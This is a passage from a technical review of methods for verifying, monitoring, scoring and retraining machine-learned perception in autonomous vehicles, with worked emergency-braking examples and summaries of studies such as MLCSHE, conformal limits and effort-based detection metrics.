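Conformal prediction gives a limit on errors without any model of how they arise. The engineer records N test runs, notes the largest error in each and sorts these values in ascending order. The limit is the value at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, which keeps the risk of exceeding it to at most α. With 99 runs and α = 5 per cent, this is the 95th smallest value, and the largest error in a new run will stay within it with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

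The only statistical assumption is that the new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of the runs is equally likely. Errors within a run may depend on one another in any way, because each run contributes only one value. The method therefore suits emergency braking, where misses in successive frames are rarely independent.

An engineer could apply it to the deadline for detection by recording 999 approaches to different obstacles and noting the distance at which the camera first detects each one. If the shortest of these distances is 58 metres, the chance that the camera first detects the obstacle at less than 58 metres on a new approach is at most 1 in 1,000. A car at 25 m/s would then meet its deadline of 51.6 metres with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent, provided that the controller acts on the first detection.

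A single limit for a whole run must be wide enough for the hardest part of the route. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, studied a small racing car that navigates by lidar. Most of its large errors came near the corner of the track, so a limit wide enough for the corner would be far too wide on the straight.

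The method divides the states into regions and calculates a separate limit for each, using the largest error that each run produced inside that region. The regions share the total allowed risk that a limit fails. With five regions and a total of 5 per cent, each might get 1 per cent. The chance that at least one limit fails is at most the sum of the individual chances, so it is no more than 5 per cent. A search program chooses the borders and the shares of risk using a separate set of runs, because limits calculated from the runs that shaped the regions could be too narrow.

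A second program then calculates every state the vehicle could reach at each step with any error up to the local limit. If none of these states touches a wall, the vehicle has at least a 95 per cent chance of avoiding the walls.

Geng and colleagues compared this method with an earlier conformal method, whose limits vary with time instead of position. The first test was Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. With seven regions, the total width of the reachable sets was 4.36, which is 21 per cent less than the 5.51 for the best version of the earlier method. With two regions, the new method did worse than the old one. The improvement also required 256 hours of calculation instead of 48.

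For the racing car, the gain was very small. The total area of the reachable sets fell from 2.469 to 2.456 square metres, and the guaranteed distance from the wall rose from about 20 to 21 centimetres. Most of the difficulty came from the controller, which always steers fully left or fully right. Whenever the error limit made the steering direction uncertain, the program had to follow both possibilities.

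A 5 per cent risk is also far too high for an emergency brake. For a risk of 1 in 10,000 with a single limit, an engineer needs at least 9,999 runs, because the formula gives no finite limit with fewer. If five regions share the risk equally, each needs data from at least 49,999 runs. Dividing the road into more regions gives tighter limits only if every region has enough data.

### When the road differs from the data

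All of these methods combine a model of the vehicle with measurements of the detector, and a change in conditions can affect either. Darkness changes what the camera detects, while rain on the road also changes how the car brakes.

| Method | Main assumption about the detector | Guarantee | After a change in light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception contract | none | safe while every estimate is within the contract | the contract still holds, but the measured precision does not |
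| Markov chain | error rates depend only on the state and the listed conditions | a collision probability within the model | needs a new confusion matrix |
| Conformal limits | new runs are exchangeable with the recorded ones | the vehicle stays within the calculated sets in a chosen share of runs | needs new test runs |

A contract is least affected by a change in light, because it depends only on the vehicle and its controller. If the car must detect an obstacle by 51.6 metres at noon, it must do so at midnight too. But the engineer no longer knows how often the detector will meet that requirement.

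A wet road changes the contract. At 25 m/s the deadline moves from 51.6 to 90.6 metres, so all three checks in the small braking chain come too late. The probability of a collision rises from 0.004 to 100 per cent, even if the camera detects the obstacle every time. A new confusion matrix would not show this, because the fault is in the model of the brakes.

Conformal limits can handle difficult pictures if the recorded runs contain them. In the Mountain Car test, Geng and colleagues trained the network on sharp pictures and then ran it on blurred ones, and the limits still held in about 95 per cent of new runs. But the runs used to set the limits had the same blur as the test runs, so the experiment does not show what would happen if the blur became worse after the limits were set.

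These limits also depend on the controller, because the recorded runs come from the complete closed loop. A new controller takes the car through different states, so the engineer has to record the runs again. A confusion matrix is easier to reuse because it gives error rates for each state separately. An engineer can combine it with a new controller and recalculate the chain without collecting more pictures.

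The hardest question for the Markov chain is which conditions need their own matrix. Watson and colleagues have an expert list the conditions in advance and supply pictures for each. They separated bright from dark, but low sun, spray and a dirty lens also affect a car's camera. The collision probability does not cover any condition the expert leaves out.

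## How is the dangerous boundary found in a full driving simulator and watched on the road?

When a car approaches a stationary obstacle, its speed and distance determine almost everything except the detector's output, so an engineer can draw the region of uncertainty on a chart with two axes. Describing the situation of a complete self-driving system in city traffic takes many more numbers, for the shape of the road, the weather, the time of day and the people and vehicles around the car. The detector also outputs several objects instead of a yes or no, each with a position that changes from frame to frame, and a wrong position can be as dangerous as missing an object.

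*Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) studies a system described by 29 numbers. If each number could take only two values, the system would have about 537 million combinations. One run in the CARLA simulator took about five minutes, so trying them all would take about 5,100 years. Even the earlier grid of 4,961 speeds and distances, with two runs at each point, would take 34 days at that pace.

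The CARLA simulator also moves pedestrians at random, so two runs with the same starting conditions can end differently. A small change in the detector's output can have a large effect later, because other parts of the driving software may use neural networks too. The same point on the map can therefore be safe in one run and unsafe in another. Sharifi and colleagues choose a probability, such as 10 per cent, and look for points where about that share of similar runs break the specification. They call these points the hazard boundary.

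### Evolving scenarios and detector outputs together

The method, MLCSHE (ML Component Safety Hazard Envelope), is an evolutionary algorithm, which scores a population of candidates and makes new ones by combining and altering the best. MLCSHE keeps two populations.

One contains scenarios, each with seven settings that cover the road, the start and end of the route, pedestrian density, the time of day and the weather.

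The other contains detector behaviours. A behaviour consists of up to two objects that the detector reports during the run, whether or not they exist. Eleven numbers describe each object: its type (vehicle or pedestrian), the times when the detector starts and stops reporting it, and the four edges of the box around it in the picture at each of those times. Between the two times, the box moves steadily from its first position to its last. In early trials, the search chose a new box for every frame, and the objects moved at random.

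A scenario has no score of its own, because its danger depends on what the detector reports. The algorithm therefore works with pairs:

1. It creates ten random scenarios and ten random behaviours.
2. It pairs every scenario with a few selected behaviours, and every behaviour with a few selected scenarios. In the first round it tries all 100 pairs.
3. It simulates each new pair, giving the driving software the invented detector output, and records whether the car breaks the specification.
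4. It scores each pair by its closeness to the hazard boundary. A scenario or behaviour gets the score of the best pair it belongs to.
5. It selects up to three scenarios and three behaviours as partners for the next round. These are the best one and some random ones that differ enough from it.
6. It breeds new scenarios and new behaviours from those with good scores, and returns to step 2.

To score a pair, the program takes all the simulated pairs that resemble it closely enough and calculates the share that broke the specification, with a confidence interval. If p is the chosen probability, then

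score = largest gap between the interval and p ÷ the larger of p and 1 − p.

A low score means the pair is close to the boundary. Suppose p is 5 per cent. If the interval for one pair is 5 to 15 per cent, the largest gap from p is 10 percentage points and the score is 0.10/0.95 = 0.105. If the interval for another is 40 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.55/0.95 = 0.579. A pair with few similar runs has a wide interval, so its score tends to be high.

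### What the search found

Sharifi and colleagues tested MLCSHE on Pylot, an open-source self-driving program that ranked near the top of CARLA's public leaderboard and has also driven a real car. The specification required the car to stay at least 1.5 metres from the vehicle in front, and p was 10 per cent. They compared MLCSHE with random search and with a standard genetic algorithm, which evolves all 29 numbers as one unit. Each method had 1,300 runs and ten tries, and the experiment took more than 1,800 hours of computing.

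The table gives the average number of pairs each method found near the boundary, including only pairs that differ from one another by more than 20 per cent of the greatest possible difference.

| Score below | Random search | Genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 9.2 | 19.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 18.8 | 57.5 |
| 0.15 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 82.0 |
| 0.20 | 17.0 | 29.8 | 101.6 |

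The genetic algorithm did better at the strictest limit, probably because it concentrates its runs in a few places. At the other limits, MLCSHE was ahead after a fifth of the runs. It was still finding new pairs at the end, while the genetic algorithm had levelled off. No method found a pair with a score below 0.01. Finding one would take roughly 4,300 similar runs around a single point, more than three times the total available.

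The last two rows are weaker evidence because they can include pairs that are well inside the safe area. If no run near a point breaks the specification, the gap to 10 per cent is only 10 percentage points, and with enough runs the score falls to about 0.11. With 95 per cent intervals, ten runs without a violation are enough for a score below 0.20, and 13 are enough for a score below 0.15. A score below 0.10 requires some violations nearby, so the third row is better evidence. In that row, MLCSHE found three times as many pairs as the genetic algorithm.

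This scoring also puts random search at a disadvantage. Its runs are scattered across 29 dimensions, so few have enough similar runs nearby to give a narrow interval. Random search may have come near the boundary more often than its counts show.

### A boundary that belongs to no particular detector

MLCSHE varies the detector's output directly, so it needs neither the perfect detector nor the always-wrong one. It can find dangerous errors that both extremes leave out, such as a car reported in the wrong place or a false alarm that lasts a second. The calculation of U_all and U_some also covers such errors, because it considers every possible sequence of outputs. MLCSHE tries only a sample of these sequences, so it can't show that the rest are safe. It is also limited to simple detector behaviours. A detector that finds a car, loses it and finds it again already uses both objects available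 to it, so the search excludes longer flickers.

The search does not use the real detector, so the boundary remains valid when engineers retrain or replace that detector. A change to Pylot's planning or braking would still require a new search.

Real detectors may never produce some of the invented behaviours. Sharifi and colleagues reply that the car will then never reach that part of the boundary, so including it does no harm. It does use up simulations, though. The 10 per cent is therefore the share of violations among similar invented pairs, some of which may never occur in traffic, rather than a crash rate on the road.

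The result is a list of scenarios and detector outputs, with no chart an engineer could read. Sharifi and colleagues say it is extremely difficult to explain why an error leads to a violation in one scenario but not another. They intend the list mainly for a program that checks the car while it drives.

### Joining short simulations

MLCSHE is meant to save time by making better use of each run. Another way is to make the runs shorter. In *Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of AI-Based Autonomous Systems for Markovian Specifications*, Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues (2023) divide a long drive into short scenarios, analyse each one and join the results.

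The test uses two cars in Webots, a robot simulator. The second car uses its camera to follow the first and must stay between 5 and 15 metres behind it. The cars drive to a junction, where the leader turns left, turns right or goes straight on with equal probability. A box stands beyond the junction, and if it is black, the follower can mistake it for the leader. An ordinary analysis simulates the whole drive every time, so it repeats the drive up to the junction hundreds of times, even though nothing goes wrong on that stretch.

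The compositional method simulates the approach only until the distribution of the cars' final positions and directions settles down. It then starts each of the three junction scenarios from states drawn from that distribution. The cars met the specification in every run of the approach, and in 91, 90 and 88 per cent of runs for the left turn, straight road and right turn. The overall estimate is therefore

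1.00 × (0.91 + 0.90 + 0.88) / 3 = 0.90.

The ordinary analysis gave 0.88 and needed 3.85 times as many simulator steps as the compositional method, taking six hours rather than a little over two. With Halton sampling, the ratio of steps was 4.18. To find just one counterexample, the compositional method needed fewer than half as many steps on average.

A second test added an obstacle before the approach, either a wall across half the road or three oil barrels. The cars met the specification in 63 per cent of runs with the wall, compared with 94 per cent with the barrels. An engineer who had only the overall estimate of 73 per cent would not know that the wall was the main problem.

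The ordinary analysis of this longer drive gave 0.69, although it reached its limit of 100 runs before its results settled. In all four comparisons, two for each test, the joined estimate was 2 to 5 percentage points higher than the ordinary one. Differences this small could be due to chance, but all four are in the direction of overestimating safety.

The method assumes that the specification is "Markovian", the term used in the title, which means that one can judge each moment without knowing what came before. "The distance is always above zero" can be checked this way, but "the car never brakes hard twice within ten seconds" cannot, because the first braking may happen in one scenario and the second in the next. *Towards Fully-Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yalcinkaya, Fremont and Seshia, 2024) names specifications that depend on the past as the next step.

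The states passed from one scenario to the next must also include everything that affects the rest of the drive. The six numbers used in these tests give the position and direction of the two cars but not their speeds. Leaving out speed may matter little when both cars have a target speed of 40 km/h, but it would matter a great deal for emergency braking. A controller with a one-second lockout, like the one in the earlier example, would also need its timer included in the state.

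### Forecasting a violation while driving

A run-time monitor is a program that checks the detector's output and the driving conditions during the journey and intervenes when their combination comes close to the hazard boundary. It might warn the driver, slow the car or switch to a simpler backup system.

In the doctoral thesis *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, Sharifi (2024) argues that a monitor should predict violations by the whole system rather than the network's mistakes, because many mistakes do no harm. For example, a car that takes an animal for a pedestrian still stops. Many existing monitors are designed to detect the mistakes themselves, for instance by flagging pictures unlike the network's training data. The thesis presents the hazard boundary and a monitor as two parts of one approach. The monitor could use the boundary that MLCSHE finds, but in the tests it was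 trained on ordinary simulated runs.

Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) describe this monitor in detail in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*. It forecasts how close the vehicle will come to a violation in the next three seconds, which they treat as the minimum time a person needs to take over at 30 mph. Its inputs are the network's recent outputs, conditions such as the weather, and recent measurements of how far the vehicle actually was from its limit. It predicts a range of values for each of the three seconds. At the middle setting, it warns if the median forecast reaches the limit. At the most cautious setting, it warns if the forecast chance of staying within the limit is below 99.5 per cent in any second.

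They tested the monitor on recordings from two simulators, one of an aircraft taxiing and one of a car keeping to its lane. The results are for the most accurate of four forecasting networks.

| Requirement | Setting | Violations predicted | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft within 5 m of the centre line | middle | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| Aircraft within 5 m of the centre line | cautious | over 99.9% | 92.4% |
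| Aircraft heading within 5° | middle | 61.8% | 80.4% |
| Aircraft heading within 5° | cautious | 93.2% | 30.8% |
| Car within 5 m of the centre line | middle | 62.7% | 88.0% |
| Car within 5 m of the centre line | cautious | 98.5% | 60.5% |

The monitor's excellent result for the aircraft's position is probably a poor guide to how it would perform in other uses. In many of the runs, the aircraft followed an imaginary line more than 5 metres from the real one and stayed there. Once the aircraft is past the limit, its current position is enough to predict that it will still be past it three seconds later. The other two requirements look like harder tests, and on them the monitor either missed more than a third of the violations or gave many false warnings.

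In the car test, the monitor gave about 147 correct warnings and 97 false ones at its cautious setting. But about a third of the test recordings contained a violation. If violations were 100 times rarer on the road and the monitor gave the same number of false warnings, it would give about 1.5 correct warnings for every 97 false ones. A monitor that braked hard at each warning would cause the same trouble as the phantom braking described earlier. Sharifi and colleagues did not let the monitor intervene, so the tests do not show what its warnings would prevent or cause.

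The three-second horizon is a bigger problem for emergency braking than computing time. A forecast takes about 2 milliseconds, in which a car at 25 m/s travels 5 centimetres. At that speed on a dry road, the deadline for detection comes about 2.1 seconds before the collision, so a three-second warning leaves 0.9 seconds to spare. On the wet road, the deadline comes 3.6 seconds before the collision, so the warning is too late. The monitor would be more useful if it forecast the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance, which reaches zero at the deadline.

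### Correcting the detector's output

A program can also replace a dangerous output with a more cautious one instead of warning about it. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) start from a perception contract, which gives the outputs to expect for each true state. The true state is unknown while the car is driving, so they reverse the contract. For each output, a network estimates the set of true states that could have produced it.

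Suppose the camera reports a car 60 metres ahead, and such reports can come from true distances between 52 and 66 metres. The program gives the controller the riskiest of these, 52 metres, and the controller brakes as if that were the true distance. The program chooses only from states inside a safe invariant set, a set of states the car can always remain in if it acts correctly.

Miao and colleagues prove that the car never leaves this set if the controller is safe when perception is perfect, the estimated set always contains the true state, and any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The last condition resembles monotonic safety, which Cleaveland and colleagues found to fail in some simple braking systems. Whether that condition holds also depends on which dangers are counted. Here the only dangers are leaving the lane and hitting the car in front, so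 braking early always seems cautious, even with another car close behind.

They tested the method in CARLA on a cruise control system that steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers gave 54 scenarios. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but with real detectors the car crashed or left its lane in all 45 scenarios with fog or rain, which the researchers had chosen to be difficult. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe, or 73 per cent. In the other 12, the true state fell outside the estimated set at some point. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time.

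The correction rescued all 15 of the bad-weather scenarios with the simplest steering controller, but only 12 and 6 with the other two. All three controllers used the same program for speed and braking, so in many of the remaining failures the car probably left its lane. The 73 per cent figure is therefore weaker evidence about braking than it appears.

The correction increased journey time by 2.8 per cent on average, compared with perfect perception. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign that the correction seldom interferes unnecessarily. But braking hard without need, even once and briefly, could cause a rear-end collision while barely changing the journey time.

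### When the monitor relies on the same camera

Sharifi's forecaster needs the vehicle's true distance from its limit. On a taxiway, satellite positioning can supply this. For emergency braking, the forecaster would need the true distance to the obstacle, which is what the detector is supposed to find. If the camera misses a stopped car and the forecaster has no other source for that distance, it will forecast a clear road.

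Radar is an independent source, but the 30-metre radar in the earlier worked example does not reach the region of uncertainty, so the monitor would have no independent measurement where one matters most. A longer-range radar would solve this, but the controller could then use it directly, which would shrink the region of uncertainty.

A monitor that checks for unfamiliar images doesn't need the distance, and Sharifi mentions one that other researchers designed for emergency braking. It can detect that fog has spoiled the image, but not whether there is a car in the fog.

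The correction method is similarly limited because it can adjust a wrong distance but has no distance to adjust when the detector misses a car completely. If the detector might miss a car at any range, there could be a stopped car just ahead whenever it reports "no obstacle", so a program that always acted on the riskiest possibility would brake on every empty road.

This changes if tests show that the detector reliably finds obstacles by a certain distance, say 58 metres. A report of "no obstacle" then means that the next 58 metres are clear, which is enough for a car at 25 m/s to stop on a dry road. On the wet road, the monitor would have to slow the car to about 19.6 m/s (71 km/h) so that it could stop within 58 metres. The monitor needs only the car's speed and the road's grip to do this. If rain also makes the detector unreliable at 58 metres, the monitor has to slow the car further,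 to just under 13.6 m/s (49 km/h), where the radar alone is enough.

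## Can perception be scored and trained by the errors that matter?

A run-time monitor has to work with whatever detector the car has. Engineers who are still choosing or training a detector can aim for one that makes fewer dangerous errors, but the usual scores are a poor guide to how many of those errors a detector makes.

The most common score is mean average precision, which combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reports that match a real object. Lowering the threshold for reporting an object raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, and mean average precision is the mean of that figure over types of object, such as cars and pedestrians. The nuScenes Detection Score, which belongs to a large public collection of recorded drives,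 also includes errors in an object's position, size, heading and speed.

Neither score depends on whether the car could hit the object. Missing a car 5 metres ahead counts the same as missing one 80 metres behind, if both are within the test's range.

### Zones around the car

One remedy is to calculate which objects could take part in a collision and require the detector to find only those. The area that contains them is called a perception zone. In *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation*, Topan, Leung and colleagues (2022) call a zone complete if it contains every safety-critical object, and sound if it contains nothing else. They insist on completeness because an incomplete zone leaves dangerous errors out of the test, whereas an unsound one makes the test stricter than necessary.

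A circle around the car with its stopping distance as the radius leaves out some moving objects that the car could hit before it stops. At 10 m/s, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 3.5 m/s² stops in 19 metres, which takes 3.4 seconds. An oncoming car at a constant 10 m/s covers 34 metres in that time, so the two can collide even if they start about 53 metres apart, far outside the circle.

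Topan and colleagues replace the circle with a calculation called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Five numbers describe a pair of cars: the other car's position relative to the first (two numbers), its relative heading, and the two speeds. Call these five numbers z, and let V(z) be the smallest gap the cars could reach from z within a given time, with a negative gap meaning that they overlap. A program starts from the present gap and works backwards in time. In simplified form, each step is

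new V(z) = the smaller of gap(z) and the lowest V that any moves by the two cars can lead to.

The zone consists of all states in which V is negative. In most uses of this method, one car tries to avoid the collision. Here both cars may move towards it, because the first car's planner might happen to steer that way. This makes the zone larger, but it stays complete for any planner that brakes at least as promptly and as hard as the calculation assumes.

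Topan and colleagues worked this out only for false alarms. They required that the detector not report a non-existent vehicle that could make the car brake harder than 3.5 m/s² after a half-second delay. They ran a published detector on nuScenes recordings, and it produced 4,644 false alarms, of which only 35 were in the calculated zone. A circle based on stopping distance was too strict, because it contained 305 false alarms, and it still missed 13 of the 35.

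In *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026) object that calculating the zone in advance takes more than 200 seconds, which they consider too slow for real use. That matters little for scoring a detector, because the program does the calculation once and then looks up each object in 4.5 milliseconds. The published version's speed limit of 20 m/s (72 km/h) is a bigger restriction, because the region of uncertainty in the earlier worked example begins at 18.3 m/s on a dry road.

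The zone can be smaller when the car's next manoeuvre is known. A follow-up paper, *Refining Obstacle Perception Safety Zones via Maneuver-Based Decomposition* (2023), used separate zones for particular manoeuvres, which were up to 76 per cent smaller and still complete.

### A relevance estimate for an unknown planner

Mori, Storms and Peters (2023), in *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories*, treat the planner as unknown. They call an object irrelevant if it cannot limit the set of safe actions open to the car, whatever the other driver does. They took a safe driver's duties, such as being able to stop behind a car that brakes suddenly, from German traffic law and turned each into an equation with worst-case values.

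For a car following another, the gap at which the car in front becomes relevant is

v₁t + ½At² + (v₁ + At)²/2b − v₂²/2A,

plus an allowance for the size of the vehicles. Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, t is the reaction time (1.5 seconds), b is the braking the rear car can rely on (7 m/s²) and A is the most that tyres can deliver (10 m/s²). The rear car accelerates at A throughout its reaction time, and the front car brakes at A.

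The gap is 132 metres if both cars travel at 25 m/s, and 163 metres if the front car has almost stopped. The 163-metre gap is about three times the 51.6 metres at which the car in the worked example must detect a stationary obstacle. Much of the difference comes from the assumption that the rear car speeds up from 25 to 40 m/s in 1.5 seconds, which no ordinary car can do. Without that assumption, the 163-metre gap would shrink to 82 metres.

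In recordings of German motorways, objects were relevant at up to about 250 metres when the car was following them and up to 400 metres in other situations. The recorded stretches were only about 420 metres long, so longer ones might have contained relevant objects even further away. Mori and colleagues know of no established way to validate the estimate of which objects are relevant. They propose taking a program that predicts human driving and running it first with all the objects, then with only those estimated to be relevant. If its predictions are worse the second time, the estimate has left out something that matters.

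Researchers also lack a standard definition of a critical object. Gamerdinger and colleagues labelled 5.5 million objects in simulated accident scenarios. One of their two rules marks an object as critical if it could cross the path the car took. Established measures such as time to collision agreed poorly with the labels, scoring between 0.09 and 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on the labels scored 0.94, but its decision threshold was chosen using the test data. This result mainly shows that a program can learn to reproduce the labels. It doesn't show whether the labels identify the objects that cause crashes.

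### How zones differ from the region of uncertainty

A zone classifies the objects around a car, whereas the region of uncertainty classifies whole situations for a given controller, brakes and other sensors. When the car from the worked example is travelling at 15 m/s, 25 metres from a stationary vehicle, a collision is physically possible, so a complete zone for misses must contain the vehicle. The situation is still outside the region of uncertainty because the radar stops the car. At 25 m/s and 45 metres, the vehicle is also in the zone, but the situation is outside the region because the car crashes even with a perfect detector.

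A score based on the zone would penalize the detector for a miss in both cases, even though a better detector would not change whether the car crashes. However, the engineer can use the zone before anyone has chosen the controller or the radar.

### Scoring an error by the braking it demands

Whether an object is inside a zone is a coarse measure, because an object just inside the border counts as much as one the car is about to hit. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2020) combines an object's speed, distance, size and potential for damage into a single safety score. *EPSM* (2025) adds errors in lane detection. Such a score makes detectors easy to compare, but it has no physical unit, so an engineer cannot check it against the car's braking ability.

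Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, use physical units and score misses and false alarms separately. For a stationary obstacle at distance R, a car with speed v and reaction time t needs a deceleration of

v² / 2(R − vt).

If the obstacle is moving, the closing speed replaces v, and for misses the calculation also includes the obstacle's acceleration. The score for a miss, Maximum Deceleration Rate, is the highest deceleration needed at any moment while the detector misses the object, capped at 10 m/s². The score for a false alarm, False Speed Reduction, is the average deceleration needed multiplied by the duration of the alarm, which gives the speed the car would lose. In one scene, a false alarm that lasted 12 seconds and required gentle braking of 1.46 m/s² scored 17.5 m/s. Another required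 6.4 m/s² but lasted only 1.5 seconds, and scored 9.5 m/s.

The score for misses can distinguish between two detectors with the same recall. Suppose an engineer tests both on two recorded approaches to stationary cars at 25 m/s. The first car comes into view at 100 metres and the second at 70 metres. Together, the recordings contain 200 frames showing the cars, taken at 30 frames a second. Each detector misses a car in 30 of them, so each has a recall of 85 per cent.

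| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 85% | 85% |
| Approach with the miss | first | second |
| Distance when found | 75 m | 45 m |
| Deceleration needed | 5.0 m/s² | 9.6 m/s² |
| Result on a dry road | stops | hits at 37 km/h |

With the half-second delay and 8 m/s² of braking from the worked example, the car stops with detector A and crashes with detector B. The deadline of 51.6 metres is the distance at which the car needs all 8 m/s² to stop in time. On the wet road, where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it crashes with either detector.

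The score doesn't account for sensors outside the system under test. If a car is travelling at 15 m/s and its camera misses a stationary car until it is 25 metres away, the score is 6.4 m/s², in the most severe of the four classes Kaul and colleagues use. But if the moving car also has a radar with a 30-metre range, it has already begun to react by then and stops in time.

### Did the rankings change?

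Kaul and colleagues scored three systems on nuScenes and a second collection of recorded drives, Argoverse 2. AB3DMOT and CenterPoint use lidar, and BEVFusion uses lidar and cameras. The table gives the results for cars. Each miss or false alarm counts once, however many frames it lasts.

| Recordings | System | Misses | Total deceleration needed (m/s²) | False alarms | Total speed lost (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
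| nuScenes | AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 7,550 | 36,239 | 60,242 |
| nuScenes | CenterPoint | 3,554 | 8,247 | 40,172 | 39,955 |
| nuScenes | BEVFusion | 3,865 | 9,766 | 3,440 | 4,723 |
| Argoverse 2 | AB3DMOT | 9,074 | 21,214 | 56,614 | 5,315 |
| Argoverse 2 | CenterPoint | 8,162 | 16,419 | 108,054 | 12,025 |
| Argoverse 2 | BEVFusion | 8,617 | 19,261 | 7,490 | 1,780 |

On nuScenes, AB3DMOT had fewer false alarms than CenterPoint, but they lasted longer and would have slowed the car more, so CenterPoint ranks ahead when errors are scored by total deceleration instead of by count. Scoring by deceleration changed none of the other seven rankings, which cover misses and false alarms for cars and trucks in both datasets.

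The total for misses mostly reflects their number, because the average deceleration needed is nearly the same for all three systems, between 2.0 and 2.5 m/s² for cars. That average includes many objects that are not in the way, because the program uses no lane map and scores any object whose possible positions in the next five seconds overlap with the car's. This test admits 98 per cent of all misses. Among the missed cars on nuScenes that required a deceleration of at least 4 m/s², about 90 per cent were never in the car's path. A stricter test of whether a collision is possible admitted only 2 per cent of misses, but it assumes that each vehicle keeps to one predicted path.

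Errors in position can change a comparison more. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared a lidar system that also receives roadside sensor data with the same type of system without it. The system with roadside data scored 67.5 against 57.0 on mean average precision from the car's viewpoint. They then changed the rule for matching a reported box to a real object, so that covering the side facing the car counted for more, and the lead shrank to 55.8 against 55.1. The roadside data helped the system find objects, but the system tended to place them slightly too far away, which could make the car brake too late.

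### Can recorded drives show what would have happened?

All of these scores can be calculated from recordings, but a recording cannot show how the car would have reacted to the detector's errors. A missed detection might have changed the car's speed, and therefore every later image, but the recorded images stay the same.

The results of Kaul and colleagues show this problem clearly. The worst false alarm on nuScenes has a speed loss of 200 m/s (720 km/h), equal to 20 seconds of braking at the 10 m/s² cap. A real car would have stopped within a few seconds, but the recorded car kept driving, so the formula kept adding speed loss at the full-braking rate.

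A score from recordings can still be useful if it predicts what happens in a closed loop, which researchers can test. Liao and colleagues report that, in closed-loop simulation, the collision rate had a correlation of 0.70 with mean average precision and 0.81 with the nuScenes Detection Score. The correlation rose to 0.93 when they averaged the nuScenes score with a measure of whether each reported box covers the real object, as seen from the car, and is no further away than the object. Statistically, the combined score accounts for 86 per cent of the variation in collision rates, compared with 49 per cent for mean average precision.

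Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested 16 detectors in a complete driving system in the CARLA simulator. They too found that the nuScenes Detection Score predicted driving performance better than average precision did. They advise against relying only on scores that measure how much an error changes a planner's output, even though these seem closer to the driving task.

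The evidence for complete driving systems is similar. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares the scores of eight driving methods on recordings with their results in a simulator. The distance between the planned path and the human driver's path did not predict the simulator results. A score that includes safety predicted them with a rank correlation of 0.90, although some methods still ranked differently in the simulator. The correlation for that score's collision component alone was only 0.45, because nearly all the methods scored close to the maximum on it.

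A correlation across detectors helps an engineer choose between them, but the engineer has to simulate the situation to learn whether a particular miss would have caused a crash. Kaul and colleagues recommend their scores for finding candidates and say the scores do not replace closed-loop tests. Used this way, the scores serve the same purpose as Dreossi and colleagues' picture search.

### Retraining on counterexamples

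After a search finds dangerous errors, the misclassified pictures can be added to the training set. Dreossi and colleagues retrained the cow detector described earlier with pictures that the original network had misclassified added to its training set. They trained one version with the usual objective and another with a different one. Both versions classified about 92 per cent of the validation pictures correctly, but the car still hit the obstacle in the simulator with either version.

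The car hit the obstacle more slowly than before because the new networks detected it earlier and the car began to brake sooner. A detector can improve and still miss the deadline for detection. In the worked example at 25 m/s, moving the first detection from 45 metres to 50 halves the impact speed but doesn't prevent the crash. Both cases violate the requirement "The distance is always above zero", so an engineer who looks only at pass or fail would conclude that retraining had achieved nothing.

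Dreossi and colleagues do not give the impact speeds, so the size of the benefit is unknown. They conclude that retraining on some counterexamples may not eliminate all of them, and they suggest combining retraining with safety checks that run while the car drives.

### The hinge-loss experiment

A network learns by adjusting its internal numbers to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong its answers are on the training pictures. In a second experiment, Dreossi and colleagues used a version called hinge loss, which for two classes is

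loss = max(0, k + confidence in the wrong answer − confidence in the right answer).

With k = −0.1, the loss is meant to discourage confident mistakes. It is zero unless the network's confidence in a wrong answer exceeds its confidence in the right one by more than 0.1. If the network gives "not cow" 0.54 and "cow" 0.46 for a picture of a cow, the loss is zero. If it gives them 0.70 and 0.30, the loss is 0.3.

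The network trained with k = −0.1 classified 89 per cent of the counterexamples correctly, but only 50 per cent of the ordinary test pictures. Dreossi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off for better accuracy on counterexamples and call the result very preliminary.

A less favourable explanation is that the network may have learned to give both answers a confidence of about 0.5 for every picture. When k is negative, a confidence of exactly 0.5 gives a loss of zero, so training has nothing to correct. The published results are consistent with this. Log loss, another measure of error, was between 0.68 and 0.70 on both sets of pictures, and a network that always gives 0.5 has a log loss of 0.69. If most of the counterexamples were missed cows, a network that always gave "cow" a confidence slightly above 0.5 would classify most of them correctly without having learned to recognise a cow,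 but it would also make a car brake on an empty road.

### Weighting the training by risk

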